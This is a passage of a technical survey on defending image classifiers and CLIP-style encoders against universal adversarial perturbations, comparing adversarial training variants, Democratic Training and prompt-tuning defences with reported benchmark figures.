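Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal patterns for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten at random to about half of the images. For each image, they used the smallest multiple of the pattern that changed the label, because adding the full pattern caused more overfitting. A new pattern computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. The rate rose to 80.0% after a second round with ten new patterns, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations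 With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that networks overfit to the fixed set of patterns.

A pattern is fitted to one set of weights, so testers have to recompute the attack after any defence. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier, the best pattern shifts every score by 3. Suppose retraining reverses the signs of half of the 10,000 weight differences, and the classifier still works well. The old pattern now pushes the score up at half the pixels and down at the rest, so its total effect is zero. A new pattern that follows the new signs shifts every score by 3 again. Someone who tested only the old pattern would think the classifier was protected, although it is as vulnerable as before.

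If a defence adds a step that cleans or checks the input, the new search also has to include that step. Mummadi and colleagues criticise earlier defences against universal patterns for assuming that the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

### Updating one pattern during training

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, keep changing the pattern while the network learns. They look for weights $w$ that do well against the worst pattern within the norm bound:

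$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\ell(w,x+v,y)\big].$$

The method starts with some pattern $v$ and repeats two steps for each batch $B$ of images:

1. Add $v$ to the images and update the weights to lower the loss on the correct labels.
2. Update the pattern to raise the loss, then project it back into the norm bound:
$$v\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(v+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\in B}[\nabla_v\,\ell(w,x+v,y)]\big)\Big).$$

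The method carries the pattern over to the next batch, so it never has to compute one from scratch. This takes roughly twice as much computation as normal training. A more efficient version computes both gradients in the same pass through the network and adds almost no computation.

Ordinary adversarial training computes a new perturbation for every image, which took seven gradient steps in the version that Shafahi and colleagues used for comparison. They attacked each finished CIFAR-10 network with a newly computed universal pattern, using the same cap of 8 as in training:

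| Training method | Approximate cost | Accuracy without attack | With a new universal pattern | With image-specific perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, one step per image | 2 | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, seven steps per image | 8 | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% | – |

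For an operator worried only about universal patterns, universal training is clearly better than the seven-step method here, because it keeps six more points of accuracy with a quarter of the computation. But it protects much less against perturbations computed for a single image. When Shafahi and colleagues updated the pattern with Adam instead of the sign rule, accuracy was 91.6% with a universal pattern but only 2.6% with image-specific perturbations.

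The defence reduced normal accuracy more on ImageNet. Universal training lowered AlexNet's normal accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5% and raised its accuracy under a new universal pattern from 3.9% to 42.0%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack.

### Sharing perturbations within a batch

An attacker who can choose a separate change for each image could always choose the same one for all of them. The worst average loss from image-specific perturbations is therefore at least as high as the worst from a universal pattern:

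$$\max_v\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+v,y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{r}\ \ell(x+r,y)\big].$$

Ordinary adversarial training therefore also protects against universal patterns, but it makes the network resist many changes that a universal attacker could not use. Mummadi and colleagues argue that this lowers accuracy unnecessarily. Their shared adversarial training splits each batch into groups of $s$ images and computes one perturbation per group. A batch of 128 images with $s=64$ gets two perturbations, and $s=1$ is ordinary adversarial training. Because the computer processes all the groups together, the amount of computation hardly depends on $s$.

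As with the clamped losses, the search gets no extra reward for pushing the correct class's probability below 20%, so a few badly misclassified images can't dominate it.

Mummadi and colleagues measured resistance by searching for the smallest cap at which a new universal pattern made the network misclassify 75% of images. A better search might find a smaller one, so these numbers are upper limits on resistance. The table compares networks with similar normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on 200 ImageNet classes:

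| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Cap needed, out of 255 | ImageNet accuracy | Cap needed, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.3% | 14.9 | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 89.7% | 38.1 | 71.8% | 23.9 |
| Shared adversarial | 89.9% | 44.1 | 72.7% | 25.6 |

Shared and ordinary adversarial training each took 189 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 3,118 seconds for Mummadi and colleagues' version of training on a pool of precomputed patterns. Shared training has a useful advantage over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 but a small one on ImageNet. The advantage disappears for ImageNet networks with about 75% accuracy, where the caps are 19.7 for shared training and 20.2 for ordinary training.

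The clearest difference came from a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The attack had to make the network output the labels of a different, fixed scene. After ordinary adversarial training, this took a cap of 62.5 for a universal pattern and 11 for an image-specific perturbation. Shared training raised the cap needed for the universal pattern to 111.7 but lowered the one for the image-specific perturbation to 5.9.

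Mummadi and colleagues explain that an image-specific perturbation can add structure and weaken existing edges. A universal pattern can't erase edges in images it wasn't computed for, so it has to add stronger structure. Training against shared perturbations mainly teaches the network to resist added structure. This may also be why Shafahi and colleagues' networks resisted universal patterns much better than image-specific perturbations.

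*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a later approach that trains on patterns made for individual classes, because a pattern meant to cause any error contains changes related to many other classes, which may distort the decision boundaries during training.

### Repairing a finished network

A company that buys a network may not have the data or computing power to retrain it from scratch. Sun and colleagues designed Democratic Training for this case. The method uses at most 5% of the training images and took 19 minutes per network on average.

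Their method relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly activity is spread over a layer. They turn the outputs of the layer's neurons into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1, and compute

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

The entropy of four equally active neurons is 1.39, but it falls to 0.17 if one neuron has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each. Universal patterns lowered the entropy of deep layers, and Sun and colleagues interpret this as a few features of the pattern dominating the prediction. Democratic Training therefore perturbs ordinary images to lower this entropy, then trains the network to label them correctly. It doesn't need to compute a universal pattern or know the target class.

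Across seven networks, the average success rate of targeted attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while normal accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Average success rates for four other kinds of universal attack, including small visible patches, fell from 50–79% to below 3%.

These results are among the strongest published for targeted universal patterns, but they don't come from a test against an attacker who adapts to the repair. Sun and colleagues describe computing patterns for the original networks, repairing the networks and measuring the patterns again. In describing the main experiments, they don't mention searching for new patterns on the repaired networks. An adapted search could also include a term that keeps the entropy normal while raising the target's score.

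The old patterns also remained somewhat disruptive. On the repaired VGG-19, a pattern produced the target class on only 7.7% of images, but it lowered accuracy from about 66% to 43%.

Sun and colleagues compared several defences:

| Defence | Targeted success rate | Accuracy with the pattern | Change in normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 points |
| Ten known patterns for the right target | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0 |
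| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 points |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |
| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 points |
| DensePure | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 points |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances normal accuracy against stable predictions. Selective feature regeneration adds layers to repair damaged features. DensePure removes noise from several copies of each image and takes a majority vote of the resulting predictions.

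The figures for TRADES and DensePure are hard to reconcile with the others. The networks' original accuracy averaged about 83%, so a loss of 11 or 12 points should leave it near 71%, but the reported accuracy with the pattern is over 80%. These two methods may have been run on an easier set of networks, so their lead in accuracy under attack is unreliable.

### Defences for vision-language encoders

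CLIP-style encoders are harder to protect because many later systems reuse them. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) groups the defences by whether and when they change the model's parameters: during training, while handling test images, or not at all. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) notes that adversarial fine-tuning often lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, which makes defences that don't require retraining attractive.

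*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) compares many of these methods. Its own method is a form of prompt tuning, which learns small additions to a model's input and leaves the original weights alone. These are some of its ImageNet results:

| Method | Kind of defence | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | None | 59.7% | 1.2% |
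| PMG-AFT | Adversarial fine-tuning | 36.1% | 21.4% |
| FARE | Adversarial fine-tuning | 48.8% | 14.0% |
| FAP | Prompt tuning | 55.2% | 22.3% |
| SCC | Test-time | 56.0% | 49.8% |
| Closed-loop prompting | Prompt tuning | 66.0% | 58.4% |

The last two results are far better than those of the fine-tuned encoders. But the comparison gives one figure per method for accuracy under attack, without separating universal patterns from image-specific perturbations or fixed attacks from adapted ones. It is therefore weak evidence that either defence would stop a universal pattern computed with the defence in place. Jetley and colleagues' shrinking test gives reason for caution, because shrinking stopped many old perturbations but did not help against an attack confined to what remained after shrinking.

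*ReACT-CLIP* builds on evidence that CLIP's features respond differently to random noise when an image carries an adversarial perturbation. Universal perturbations may be harder to detect this way. They have to work on thousands of images, so a little added noise may affect them less than perturbations fitted to a single image.

Huang and colleagues have published a collection of universal patterns that could serve as a first test of a defence. A defence that fails against them is inadequate, but one that passes still needs to be tested with a new search for patterns. They also found that adversarial training did not protect against patches or perturbations limited in Euclidean length. Protection against small pixel changes doesn't necessarily help with natural variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested encoders on naturally difficult images in classification, segmentation and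 visual question answering, and found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

### How the patterns change after training

Training a network to resist these patterns is also a way to study them. If the training stops the network from relying on faint texture, a new search for patterns should find a different kind.

Two of the defence studies seem to disagree about what patterns made against hardened networks look like. Shafahi and colleagues found that these patterns had less geometric structure than the checkerboards and other regular shapes that worked on normal networks. Mummadi and colleagues found that patterns became smoother and sometimes resembled objects. The difference is probably due to the limits on pattern strength. Shafahi and colleagues capped it at 8 or 10, where little worked on the hardened networks, while Mummadi and colleagues increased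 it until the patterns succeeded. At the highest strengths, a pattern hid a cat in one CIFAR-10 picture so thoroughly that a person couldn't have classified it either. In the street-scene test, structure from the target scene was clearly visible in the pattern.

After either kind of adversarial training, the dominant labels were also weaker, and the network assigned the images fooled by an untargeted pattern to many more classes than the normal ImageNet network did. Jetley and colleagues had cited dominant labels as a sign that attacks use the directions that matter for classification, and Mummadi and colleagues suggest repeating that analysis on adversarially trained networks.

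Zhao and colleagues compared four ResNet-50 networks by pasting patterns of pixels over 10% of a CIFAR-10 picture. Three networks were trained normally: one on the original images, one on images that Ilyas and colleagues made to contain mainly robust features, and one on images they made to contain mainly non-robust features. The fourth was trained adversarially on the original images.

| Training | Appearance of the patterns |
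|---|---|
| Normal, original images | Object shapes with some background noise |
| Adversarial, original images | Simpler shapes, more densely connected, with much less noise |
| Normal, robust images | Less background noise, but sometimes missing parts, such as a deer's whole body |
| Normal, non-robust images | Mostly background noise |

The simpler shapes are consistent with the idea that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail. The missing body suggests that the robust images leave out useful parts of the animal. Zhao and colleagues think this could hurt a network's performance on real photographs.

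The noisy patterns are the most informative result, because when Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on non-robust images, it still classified most ordinary photographs correctly. Like Carter and colleagues' scattered pixels, the noisy patterns suggest that a pattern can look meaningless to people even if the network has learned what it contains. This weakens Zhao and colleagues' own claim about unlearned space.

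### Patterns that help the correct class

A class-wide pattern can also make a network more confident in the right answer. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, compute one such pattern $z_c$ for each class $c$:

$$\min_{\|z_c\|_\infty\le\varepsilon'}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\text{ in class }c}\big[\ell(x+z_c,c)\big].$$

The helpful pattern can change each pixel by at most 4 out of 255, half the limit for the attacks. Training teaches the network to label images with image-specific perturbations correctly and to match its own prediction for the same image with the helpful pattern added instead. TRADES trains the network to match its prediction for the unaltered image, which can reinforce a mistake if that prediction is wrong.

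On CIFAR-10, the method had 85.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 49.1% under AutoAttack, a set of strong image-specific attacks recomputed for each network. Ordinary adversarial training had 83.8% and 47.7%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 23.2% to 25.7%. These tests don't cover universal patterns.

In an ablation, replacing image-specific helpful changes with one helpful pattern per class raised normal accuracy from 84.0% to 85.2% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 47.6%. The network's gain in robustness came from two other changes, to the helpful patterns' loss and to how the predictions are averaged over time, which more than made up for this drop. Sharing patterns within each class also cut training time from 2.8 to 2.2 minutes per pass.

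It isn't clear whether a helpful "ship" pattern contains evidence of ships or only strengthens evidence already in the picture. Dong and colleagues could test this by adding the pattern to pictures of dogs. If the network then labelled them "ship", the helpful pattern would also be a class-level attack.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Using Semantic Information*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) retrain networks on targeted universal patterns. They report better resistance to several other attacks on CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, and argue that the patterns supply class information that the network has not learned. The training labels don't fit that explanation well, because a picture of a dog with a "bird" pattern keeps the label "dog", so the network learns to treat the pattern as weaker evidence of a bird.

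### What a loss of accuracy shows

A defence that makes a network less accurate on ordinary images may have removed features that helped it recognise them, but the loss can have other causes. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, ordinary adversarial fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, yet targeted patterns still succeeded on 45.5% of images. Since the fine-tuning removed so little of the network's weakness to these patterns, much of the lost accuracy may have come from the fine-tuning itself.

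A small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the features were useless. Mummadi and colleagues raised the cap on perturbation size needed to attack their CIFAR-10 network from 14.9 to 22.7 without any loss of accuracy, but the network may have replaced useful features with other cues that worked equally well.

The trained network may even have kept the fragile cue. Suppose the score in the linear example averages $-2$ on cats and $+2$ on dogs, and a pattern can raise it by 3. Training then adds a second cue, which the pattern can't affect, and the averages move to $-6$ and $+6$. The pattern now raises the average cat's score only to $-3$, so the classifier still predicts "cat", even though it uses the fragile cue exactly as before.

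Accuracy on individual classes would be more informative than overall accuracy. Researchers could train one network against "bird" patterns, another against "truck" patterns and a third against random noise of the same strength. They would first need to run a new search to confirm that "bird" patterns no longer work on the first network. If that network were worse than the other two at recognising real birds, but no worse on other classes, the most likely explanation would be that the patterns contained evidence it had used to recognise birds.
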